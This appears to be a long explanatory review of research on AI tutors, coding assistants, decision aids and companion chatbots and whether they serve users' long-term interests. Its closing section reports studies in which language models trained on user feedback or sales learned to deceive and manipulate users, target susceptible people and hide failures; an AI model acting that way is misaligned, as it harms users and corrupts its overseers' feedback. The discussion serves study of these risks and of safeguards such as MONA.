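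The trial is still good evidence that adding an assistant to a course website doesn't reliably help. It is weaker evidence that the assistant did harm, and it provides almost no evidence about how regular work with a tutor affects a student.

Jing Liu, who led the trial, released a more favorable study of a different tutor the same month. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 6,000 middle school students in Arizona got access to Goblins, a math practice site with a tutor that can talk. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But students and teachers decided how much to use it, and keen students might have done better anyway.

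### Who ran the trials, and how students used the tutors

The table puts the randomized trials side by side. Results in SD are comparable with one another, but the others depend on the test.

| Trial | Run by | Compared with | Length | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, study mode | Developer | Web search and videos | About 40 minutes per subject | About 15% higher in microeconomics; no clear difference in neuroscience |
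| *Teaching with Gemini* | Developer and partner | Standard lessons | 8 weeks | +0.258 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Khanmigo | Outside researchers | Usual remedial work, often with software | 2 school years | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Developer and platform | Human tutors | 7 weeks | 66.2% against 60.7% on the next topic (uncertain) |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Handshake AI | Human tutors; unrelated videos | 1 hour | About equal to tutors; 6.15 points above videos |
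| Kestin and colleagues | The course's own teachers | Active-learning class | One lesson each way | 4.4 against 3.6 |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | The university that built the tool | The same courses without it | 1 semester | −0.37 SD in final grades |

AI developers ran or helped to run three of the trials with favorable results, so their methods need a close look. The Sierra Leone trial's methods are strong. Google registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini. OpenAI has published much less detail about its trial, so its 15% result deserves less weight.

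However, studies by people with a stake in the tool did not always find good results. Maryland's provost and members of the division that runs the university's technology co-wrote the paper that found lower grades there.

Differences in the teachers' role fit the results better than differences in who ran the trials. In Sierra Leone, the teacher planned the lesson around the tutor and the whole class used it. In Tennessee, schools scheduled the practice but let students decide whether to chat, and any benefit seems to have come from the practice. At Maryland, using the assistant was optional, and about 85% of students never did. Scheduled use may matter because students can't learn from a tutor they don't use, but three trials in such different places can't prove that it explains the results.

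The results probably also depended on what students had without the AI tutor. A tutor can add more in a large class with too few qualified teachers than in a group of six that already has an adult and adaptive software. Oreopoulos and Low note that older learning software also had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. The gain in Sierra Leone may therefore not carry over to a well-staffed school, even if its teachers follow the same lesson plan.

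The effect of trial length is harder to judge. The two longest trials had the least favorable results, and long use could reveal harm that a one-hour session would miss, as the Chinese school records suggest. But students in these two trials also used the tutor least. Students get far more contact with an AI tutor in an eight-week trial with 15 hours of use than in a semester when most of them never try it.

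Most of the trials tested students while they were using the tutors or soon after they stopped, so they can't show whether the learning lasted for months. The Tennessee trial is the only partial check. Students who had used Khan Academy and Khanmigo in the first year scored no higher the following fall than students who hadn't. But the first year's gain was only 0.020 SD, and the trial was too small to tell whether a gain of that size lasted through the summer.

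## Will people use help that makes them work harder?

When such help is optional, most students make little use of it. Scheduled class time and a supervising adult can get them to use it more, though not always enough to improve test scores.

The main drawback of a tutor that holds back answers is the effort it requires from students. They have to make the effort right away, while the benefit comes later, in an exam or the next course. They may also fail to notice the benefit, because effective studying can feel like doing badly.

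### Why effective study can feel worse

In 2019, Deslauriers and colleagues compared lectures with active classes, in which students worked on problems themselves. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. One explanation is that students mistake the ease of following a clear lecture for understanding. Students who struggle with a problem see how much they don't yet know.

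Psychologists use the term desirable difficulties for obstacles that slow students down during practice but help them remember more later. Hofman's *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning* describes an experiment with over 400 students at seven English secondary schools. Each student read one short history passage with the help of a language model and another while taking notes, either with or without the model. When tested three days later, students did better on the passages they had taken notes on, yet many had found the model more helpful than note-taking. About a quarter of the students who took notes with the model's help copied its text into their notes, which removed the difficulty that makes notes useful. The test may have missed some of what students learned, because it covered only the passages and many students had asked the model about the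 wider history.

Other studies have found mixed results on how much students feel they learn in active classes. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little, though the courses may have differed in other ways. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports that medical students felt they learned more in active sessions than in lectures. It suggests that students who already have a degree may be better judges of their own learning. If so, beginners are the most likely to reject a tutor that is helping them, although the students who marked down a Socratic tutor in the robotics course were graduates.

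### Effort and stress with an AI tutor

In an experiment published in late 2026, Megan Ennion and colleagues at the University of Cambridge measured how hard guided help feels. As News Anyway reports, they gave 149 students aged 16 to 18 math problems above the standard of A-levels, the exams English students take at 18. They randomly assigned each student a human tutor, a chatbot called Khanmigo Lite, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The human tutors and the chatbot were supposed to guide students without giving answers.

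*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes a session with two 20-minute rounds. Students could choose how many of the eight questions to attempt, so the researchers could see who kept going.

| Help | Felt stressed afterwards | Fall in perceived difficulty between rounds (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 5.8% | 0.39 |
| Khanmigo Lite | 19.2% | 0.16 |
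| Web search | 32% | 0.15 |

By the end of the second round, students with the chatbot said they were working significantly harder than those with a human tutor. They also attempted 0.4 more questions on average than in the first round. The increase was slightly smaller in the human-tutored group, but that group attempted the most questions overall. Ennion thinks the chatbot helped students persevere but was worse than a teacher at noticing confusion and frustration. The human-tutored students may have reported less effort because the work was getting easier for them.

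With about 50 students in each group, the stress percentages amount to roughly 3, 10 and 16 students. The difference between the human tutor and web search is clear, but the difference between the chatbot and web search could easily be due to chance.

The experiment measured effort and stress in a single session, but not learning. No group used a chatbot that simply gave the answer. Students who persevere in an experiment that offers no quick answer might still choose one when they have homework due the next day.

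### An AI reading tutor that many children never opened

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) studied take-up over months in two randomized trials with 355 elementary school students. The children had access to an AI platform that gave them stories to read, with individual instruction and feedback. Schools were supposed to provide at least two 30-minute sessions a week. In each trial, some children worked alone and others worked in small groups with a human helper.

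The helpers were after-school staff in District A and middle school students in District B. They encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

| | District A (after school) | District B (during school) |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who never used the platform | 39% | 47% |
| Average weekly use, all children working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
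| Effect of a helper on reading scores | −0.05 SD (not significant) | −0.13 SD (not significant) |

The provider says students usually need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit, and neither district came close. In the weeks when children working alone used the platform, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B. But they used it in only about four weeks of trials that lasted 14 to 31 weeks, so the main problem was getting started rather than giving up partway through a session.

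Helpers raised use even though their check-ins and discussions took up about half of each session. Children with helpers also read 71% more stories in District A and 80% more in District B. But both use and stories read started from very low levels, and helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole trial in District A and 98 minutes in District B. The extra minute a week in District A was only marginally significant. This amount of encouragement didn't detectably improve reading, but the trials don't show whether 30 minutes a week would have.

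Among the children working alone, those with higher reading scores were more likely to use the platform, and those receiving special education services were less likely. A tool like this can therefore miss the students who need it most.

These results show that an AI tutor can go unused even when there are no homework answers to copy. The platform taught young children to read, so the results aren't evidence that the children were avoiding a tutor that withheld answers.

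### The five-percent problem

Educational software had this problem long before chatbots. As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use a program as its makers recommend, which is known as the five-percent problem. The rest don't log in at home or, as Barshay describes it, sit idly through scheduled screen time in class. Studies of the 5% can make a program look very effective, partly because these students tend to be unusually motivated.

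Khan Academy's own figures for Khanmigo are somewhat better. About 15% of students with access use it regularly, according to the newsletter article *The summer of the AI tutor* (AI Central, 2026). In *We built the AI study tool every parent wants* (Naim, 2026), the head of a tutoring marketplace says that almost nobody used the company's AI study tool. Naim has a commercial interest in concluding that motivation comes from people, but the low use is consistent with the other evidence.

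Goblins, the math practice site in Arizona, did better by one measure. Half of its 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, the amount associated with scores 0.11 standard deviations higher. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, which is a more common recommendation for such software.

Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, which could also speak Spanish and six other languages. Teachers chose which problems to assign, which may have helped too.

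The 0.11 SD difference is an association, and it looks too large for the software to have caused all of it. Two problems take about five minutes, according to Goblins, so 50 over a school year take about two hours. At the rates estimated for Khan Academy practice without AI, two hours would raise scores by less than 0.02 SD. Many students in the more active group did more than 50 problems, and Goblins may teach more per hour than Khan Academy, but greater motivation probably explains part of the difference. The company's website nevertheless presents the benefit of two problems a week as an effect of the software, and puts it at about 0.24 SD.

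### How low take-up shrinks the average benefit

If students who don't use a tool get nothing from it, the intent-to-treat effect is:

Average benefit = take-up × benefit to users

Suppose a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 SD, about the average for human tutoring programs in randomized trials, according to Oreopoulos and Low. The table shows the average benefit at several levels of take-up. The last column shows how many students a trial needs, using the earlier formula, 16 / d².

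| Take-up | Average benefit | Students needed in each group to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 SD | About 71,000 |
| 15% | 0.045 SD | About 7,900 |
| 50% | 0.15 SD | About 710 |
| 69% | 0.21 SD | About 370 |

If only 5% of students used a very good tutor, it would look useless in almost any trial. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours. At that rate, the same tutor's average benefit would be about 14 times as large.

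The calculation treats use as all or nothing, but a student who falls short of 12 hours may still learn something. Goblins also shows that take-up can be 50% or 6% depending on what counts as use, so a developer can't combine the take-up for two problems a week with the benefit of half an hour's use.

A less demanding tutor can do more good overall if more people use it. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.15 SD and 20% of students use it, the average benefit across all students is 0.03 SD. That is twice the average benefit of a stricter tutor that raises its users' scores by 0.30 SD but is used by only 5% of students. Developers who test only how much willing participants learn would choose the stricter one.

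### Defaults, locks and class time

An opt-in study mode respects students' choice, but they have to turn it on just when a quick answer is most tempting. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research in which advantaged families were more likely to use optional educational resources, so an opt-in mode may also widen existing gaps.

Turning study mode on by default would reach students who never look at the settings. However, defaults work when people don't bother to change them, and students have good reason to leave study mode if one tap saves half an hour of homework. Opening Khanmigo's window automatically did not lead students to send more messages, perhaps because they still had to write something. A default study mode might have more effect, since it would change the replies to questions students were already asking. Chalkbeat reports that Khan Academy's later redesign was meant to make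 productive struggle "harder to sidestep".

A teacher or school can go further and lock the mode on, as some institutions with ChatGPT Edu can. A lock stops students from switching modes in that product, but they can still open another chatbot on their phones. It also can't make them think. In Education Week's *The Big Flaw With Ed-Tech Tutoring Isn't Technological* (2026), the education writer Michael Horn argues that a fixed block of class time gets every student to a minimum level of use, but schools can't require students to use the technology well.

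Schools in Robinson and colleagues' study also planned time for the platform, but the results show that this doesn't guarantee even minimum use. In District B, children working alone averaged 18.3 minutes a week at one school and 3.2 at the other. The first school had only 25 children in the trial, but the difference suggests that scheduling sessions is not enough if they don't regularly take place. In Tennessee, scheduled sessions produced about 30 extra minutes of practice a week but little conversation with Khanmigo. Such sessions also take class time that students could spend on something else.

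### Giving students a reason to ask for help

A platform can also make copying less useful. That was the purpose of the three-in-a-row requirement that Oreopoulos and colleagues tested in an experiment with more than 6,000 students in Tennessee. A student who used the tutor to get past one question without understanding it would probably get stuck on the next.

In the first exercise, students with this rule completed 4.62 more questions on average but only 1.23 more correctly, so most of their extra answers were wrong. The rule alone did not clearly improve scores a week later. Adding the AI tutor to the rule produced a marginally significant gain of about three percentage points, which fits the idea that students need both useful help and a reason to seek it.

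The AI tutor also added about 1.64 minutes to the time students spent on a question. A school that judged the platform by how many exercises students finished would have preferred the version without AI.

A tutor could also give more help after a student has made a real effort, much as the Socratic tutor for fence equations would give the answer after six replies. This could keep students from leaving when a tutor's questions frustrate them, as LearnLM's sometimes did.

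Real effort is hard to recognize. If the tutor counts messages, students can type "idk" six times and get the answer. If it requires a serious attempt, a student who has no idea how to start may never get the answer. A tutor could ask that student for something smaller, such as which part of the question they don't understand, and then show part of the solution. None of the experiments described here compared a tutor that loosens its limits this way with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

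Schools can avoid relying on students' willingness to chat by giving the AI to human tutors instead. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that a Stanford research brief found the strongest results so far for such tools. In one study that Oreopoulos and Low cite, giving human tutors suggestions from a language model raised the share of topics students mastered by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. But the school still has to pay the tutors, so it gives up most of the savings that make AI tutoring attractive.

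### What a company risks when a rival just answers

A student who dislikes Khanmigo's questions can ask ChatGPT, which has a free version, or photograph the problem with Photomath, an app that returns a step-by-step solution. AI Central puts the price of Khanmigo at $4 a month and Photomath at about $10, so students who choose Photomath over Khanmigo are paying more to avoid the effort.

Suppose a company locks all 1,000 of its student users into study mode, and 300 leave for a rival (the numbers are invented). If those 300 had been copying answers, they learn no less than before, and some of the remaining 700 may learn more. But the change will look like a failure on any measure based on return visits.

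The risk is smaller when a school buys the product, because the school may want to lock students into study mode even though they dislike it. A company that sells directly to students has more reason to leave study mode optional, but it could still judge the mode by how much students learn instead of how often they visit. Khan Academy now tracks whether students get the next problem right on their own after AI help, according to AI Central, though this is only an early measure of learning.

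## What has been tried in coding, decision support and personal advice?

Unlike students, who have at least agreed to learn, a programmer with a deadline or someone upset about a partner may only want the problem solved. Researchers have good evidence that AI help can also leave these people worse off in some way, but much less evidence that a different design prevents this.

### Learning a new tool at work

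Among studies of working programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the closest equivalent of the classroom experiments. It gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and would write the full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

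The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports the loss as 17%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The AI did help more people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

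The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The median programmer without AI hit three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught the control group how Trio works. The control group also rated its own learning higher, so people's impressions matched their results in this study. Some programmers in the AI group wrote afterwards that they had been lazy and wished they had paid more attention.

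Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
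| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. The lower-scoring group didn't save time either, taking 24 minutes on average compared with 23 for the others. But the groups are tiny and, as in the fraction experiments, people chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

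Copying the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and did not noticeably raise scores. Extra effort evidently helps only if it goes into understanding the code.

The experiment lasted one hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. They earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which probably led them to delegate more than they would with a tool they needed for their job. However, they had to type questions into a chat window, which requires more effort than using coding agents that write and run code by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with those agents.

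Their pilot studies also show how hard it is to get people to work without AI. In the first, 35% of the participants assigned to work alone used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

### Coding assistants that teach

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two settings meant for people who want to learn as they work. In Explanatory mode, it does the task and adds short explanations of its choices. In Learning mode, it also leaves small pieces of code for the user to write.

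Shen and Tamkin mention both modes, along with ChatGPT's study mode, but did not test them. The case for Explanatory mode rests mostly on its resemblance to asking for code together with explanations, which only three people in the experiment did. The resemblance is also imperfect, because the programmers who did well had asked for their explanations, whereas the mode supplies them unasked and a busy user can scroll past them. Learning mode is harder to ignore because the program won't work until the user fills the gap, although the user can always tell the agent to fill it. Researchers could easily test either mode by repeating the Trio experiment with the mode assigned at random.

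A purpose-built learning tool provides some indirect evidence. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that the immediate learning gains of the tool's users were 0.56 SD larger than those of people using an ordinary assistant (95% CI 0.10 to 1.05). The advantage over people using a language model set up to act as a teacher was 0.34 SD, which could have been due to chance. The participants were also there to learn, so the result is weak evidence about programmers working to a deadline.

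A company would not notice the loss from its usual data. Cursor, for example, trains its model on whether users keep the AI's edits, but a programmer may keep an edit without understanding it.

### Asking for the user's answer first

In decision support, the user decides something, such as whether to approve a loan, with advice from an AI. The main danger is over-reliance, or following the AI when it is wrong. Cognitive forcing interrupts users at the moment of decision so that they don't accept the advice too quickly. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

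Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought it to AI advice. Their 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others got one of three forcing designs:

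- They had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well people found the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
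| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Forcing made no difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing, so some people were probably rejecting good advice.

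If those rates stayed the same, forcing would help only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, people would be correct on about 69% of questions without forcing and 65% with it. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, but it suggests that a delay helps on questions the AI often gets wrong and hinders people on the rest.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People did find the forcing designs more complex. However, on a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system frequently at an average of 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, which is not a significant difference. The conclusion rests mainly on a correlation between liking and trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.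 That could also mean that trusting people check less, whichever design they get.

The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who said they enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% correct on the whole task. Among people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier tested similar delays with language models and had mixed results, but they measured learning rather than decisions. In the experiment closest to the original designs, graduate students had to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's, and this had no significant effect.

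A language model that reads the user's answer before giving its own may agree with it, as the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' tests often did when a user hinted at a wrong answer. The simulated AI could not have this problem because its suggestion was fixed in advance. A developer who asks for the user's view first should therefore have the model commit to its own answer before it sees the user's.

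### Advice on personal decisions

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. Researchers can't evaluate such advice by testing people without the AI, because nobody can mark a decision to leave a partner as correct.

Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations without judging users' decisions themselves. They call an interaction disempowering if it leads a person to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows for certain that any of this happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgments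 that weren't the user's own in 1 in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in 1 in 6,000.

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one recurring pattern, Claude wrote users' romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Users sent the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next instruction.

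Users usually asked for this help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely pushed back on the answer. They also tended to approve of these exchanges unless they later regretted acting on them. Anthropic argues that reducing flattery is necessary but won't be enough, because users also hand over decisions to assistants that don't flatter them.

The researchers' classification describes a better response, in which the assistant offers several perspectives and helps users work out what they value. OpenAI announced something similar in August 2025, in the same post that promised to measure long-term usefulness. If a user asked whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT was supposed to help them think it through instead of giving a verdict. Neither company reported comparing how people fared after the two kinds of answer.

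*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 SD) that lasted all three weeks. Feeling understood by the AI explained much of the difference, while greater certainty about their own views did not. A less flattering assistant might therefore help slightly to keep people talking to their friends, although the study measured what people felt inclined to do, not what they did.

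### Four weeks of conversation

With companionship too, a pleasant chat may be weak evidence of a good long-term outcome. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

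By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. But voice users also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 minutes by text, and heavier users fared worse. If longer use does harm, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the harm that voice causes. The advantage of voice also shrank among heavy users, and those who used the neutral voice socialized less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those who used text.

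Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Steering users away from personal topics might therefore make them slightly less lonely but more dependent, so developers could not rely on it to protect users.

In the best-known finding, from Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels on these measures. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. Someone going through a bad month, for example, may talk to a chatbot more and see friends less.

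*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) had some participants talk to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others talk to a version that avoided one. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than the other version did. This benefit faded over a month of conversations, and the participants' psychological and social health did not improve. A company that chose between the versions using ratings from early chats could easily have picked the relationship-seeking one.

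### Do break reminders help?

OpenAI's August 2025 post also introduced reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. It gave no figures on whether people took the breaks, or felt better later if they did.

The four-week trial can't fill that gap, because its participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, so few would have seen a reminder meant for long sessions. And if loneliness leads to heavy use more than the reverse, reminding people to close the app would do little to make them less lonely.

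A company could find out with a much smaller trial if it tested only users who were due to see a reminder. Suppose a reminder improves well-being by 0.1 SD among the 10% of users who chat long enough to see one. The average effect across all users is then 0.01 SD, and by the earlier formula, 16 / d², a trial of all users would need about 160,000 people in each group. If the company instead randomly showed or withheld the reminder when one was due, it would need about 1,600 in each group. It would have to survey those people weeks later, because shorter sessions alone wouldn't show that anyone was better off.

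### What developers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec has been organized around five values since October 29, 2026, including human agency. Under that value, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

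In one example from OpenAI's updated Model Spec, a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states that assumption and lets the person correct it (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). The update also tells the model to check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This has a similar aim to hindsight feedback, but the model has to predict the regret, and nobody finds out whether it predicted correctly.

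The Spec limits this. It is based on faithfulness to what people intend, and OpenAI says in an explanation of its approach that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own initiative. A model that withheld help because it had decided what was good for the user would break that rule.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses dependence more directly. Under it, Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing and not encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn programming, Claude should just write it, but someone who wants to improve needs a different kind of help. Mowshowitz contrasts the two documents, writing that OpenAI relies on rules for action and Anthropic on character.

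These texts are evidence of what the companies intend. Users benefit only if training makes the model behave as described and that behavior improves their lives. On the first condition, CNA reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next.

There is little evidence on the second point. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. That doesn't show that Anthropic's training failed, because different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. A company could learn more by training two versions of a model, one with such a principle and one without, and asking each version's users months later about the decisions they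 had made.

### When the assistant should just help

An assistant should not hold back advice in an emergency. Someone who has swallowed too many pills needs to know whom to call, and asking them what they think they should do wastes time. About 1 in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues say immediate safety should come before empowerment in such cases, and that pursuing empowerment could do harm if it delayed help.

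Asking users to do part of a task themselves is also wrong when they have good reason to delegate. Sharma and colleagues note that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as with people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They don't object to deference as such either, since adults sensibly defer to experts all the time. Anthropic estimates from observational data that AI can cut the time for some work tasks by 80%, mostly tasks for which people already have the skills. Asking an experienced programmer to write part of a routine script by hand would lose much of that time saving.

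How much a user loses by relying on an assistant depends on whether they will later have to do or check the task without help. A scientist who needs Trio for one afternoon loses little by not understanding it, but a programmer who will be responsible for the code for years has to be able to find its errors. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind in finding errors.

An assistant often can't tell these two people apart from a single request. It could ask once whether they want to learn the tool or just get the job done, and remember the answer. Someone in a hurry will usually choose to get the job done, even if they regret it later, but overruling that choice could be called paternalistic. The assistant could also write the code at once and then offer to explain it or ask a question about it. The two programmers who scored 86% got their code first and asked about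 it afterwards, so this kind of help doesn't require withholding code.

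## Can aiming at long-term outcomes do harm of its own?

Aiming at long-term outcomes can do harm, because an assistant trained to leave users satisfied next month can succeed by changing what they want until they are content with less, instead of by giving good advice. Exam scores and other outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion are harder to manipulate this way, but a company can still improve its figures without helping anyone. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are good for the user, and the user may disagree.

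*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues for training on long-term well-being because people's preferences are conflicted and often biased toward immediate satisfaction. But if preferences change so easily, an assistant can change them too, so a user's later judgment is not always better than their earlier one.

### Changing the user instead of helping

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward for an action depends on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change that state. A developer then has to choose which version of the person should judge the assistant's actions.

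In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would score each exposure at −100. But the first exposure turns him into a believer, who would score each exposure at +100. The table shows the total after two exposures, assuming that leaving Bob alone is worth 0.

| Who judges | First exposure | Second exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
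| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob as he is when each exposure begins | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +200 |

If Bob judges everything at the end, the assistant earns 200 for converting him and nothing for leaving him alone. Asking users for feedback afterward carries this risk, because the assistant may have changed the person who answers.

Judging each step as it happens only delays the problem. If influence lowers the reward by c at first and then raises it by g at every later step, it increases the total reward after more than c/g later steps. For Bob, that means from the third exposure onward. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a single, irreversible change in preferences: if the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a developer who optimizes over a long enough period will reward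 the AI for causing the change.

Looking further ahead can also remove a bad incentive. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes users' trust in a platform, so an objective that includes later visits discourages it. No single time horizon is therefore safe for every kind of influence.

Using only a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, the assistant would keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows an action only if every version of the person prefers it to having no assistant, which in Bob's case rules out every action.

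A ban on all influence would rule out teaching and therapy, which people often seek because they want to change. The numbers in the table could also fit a student who hates algebra in September and enjoys it by June. The cases differ in whether the change is legitimate, and the rewards don't measure that.

### What models learned from users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to deceive and manipulate users when this raised their ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little.

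Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. But in a simulated booking service, filtering led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead talk customers out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about a risky choice, acted on the advice and then rated the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues made the choice pleasant in the short run, and the model learned to leave out its dangers. They acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic, but it shows that even users who give a rating after acting can do so before the harm appears.

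The experiments involved no real users, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to 10 steps was unstable and didn't make the models significantly more harmful. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves, but their results don't show this.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win simulated sales, votes and social media engagement. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to be truthful. A sale is a more concrete outcome than a thumbs-up, but it benefits the seller and not necessarily the buyer.

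### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a safeguard that avoids training on distant outcomes altogether. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it, while MONA looks only one step ahead:

Ordinary training maximizes: reward now + expected later rewards

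MONA maximizes: reward now + the overseer's approval

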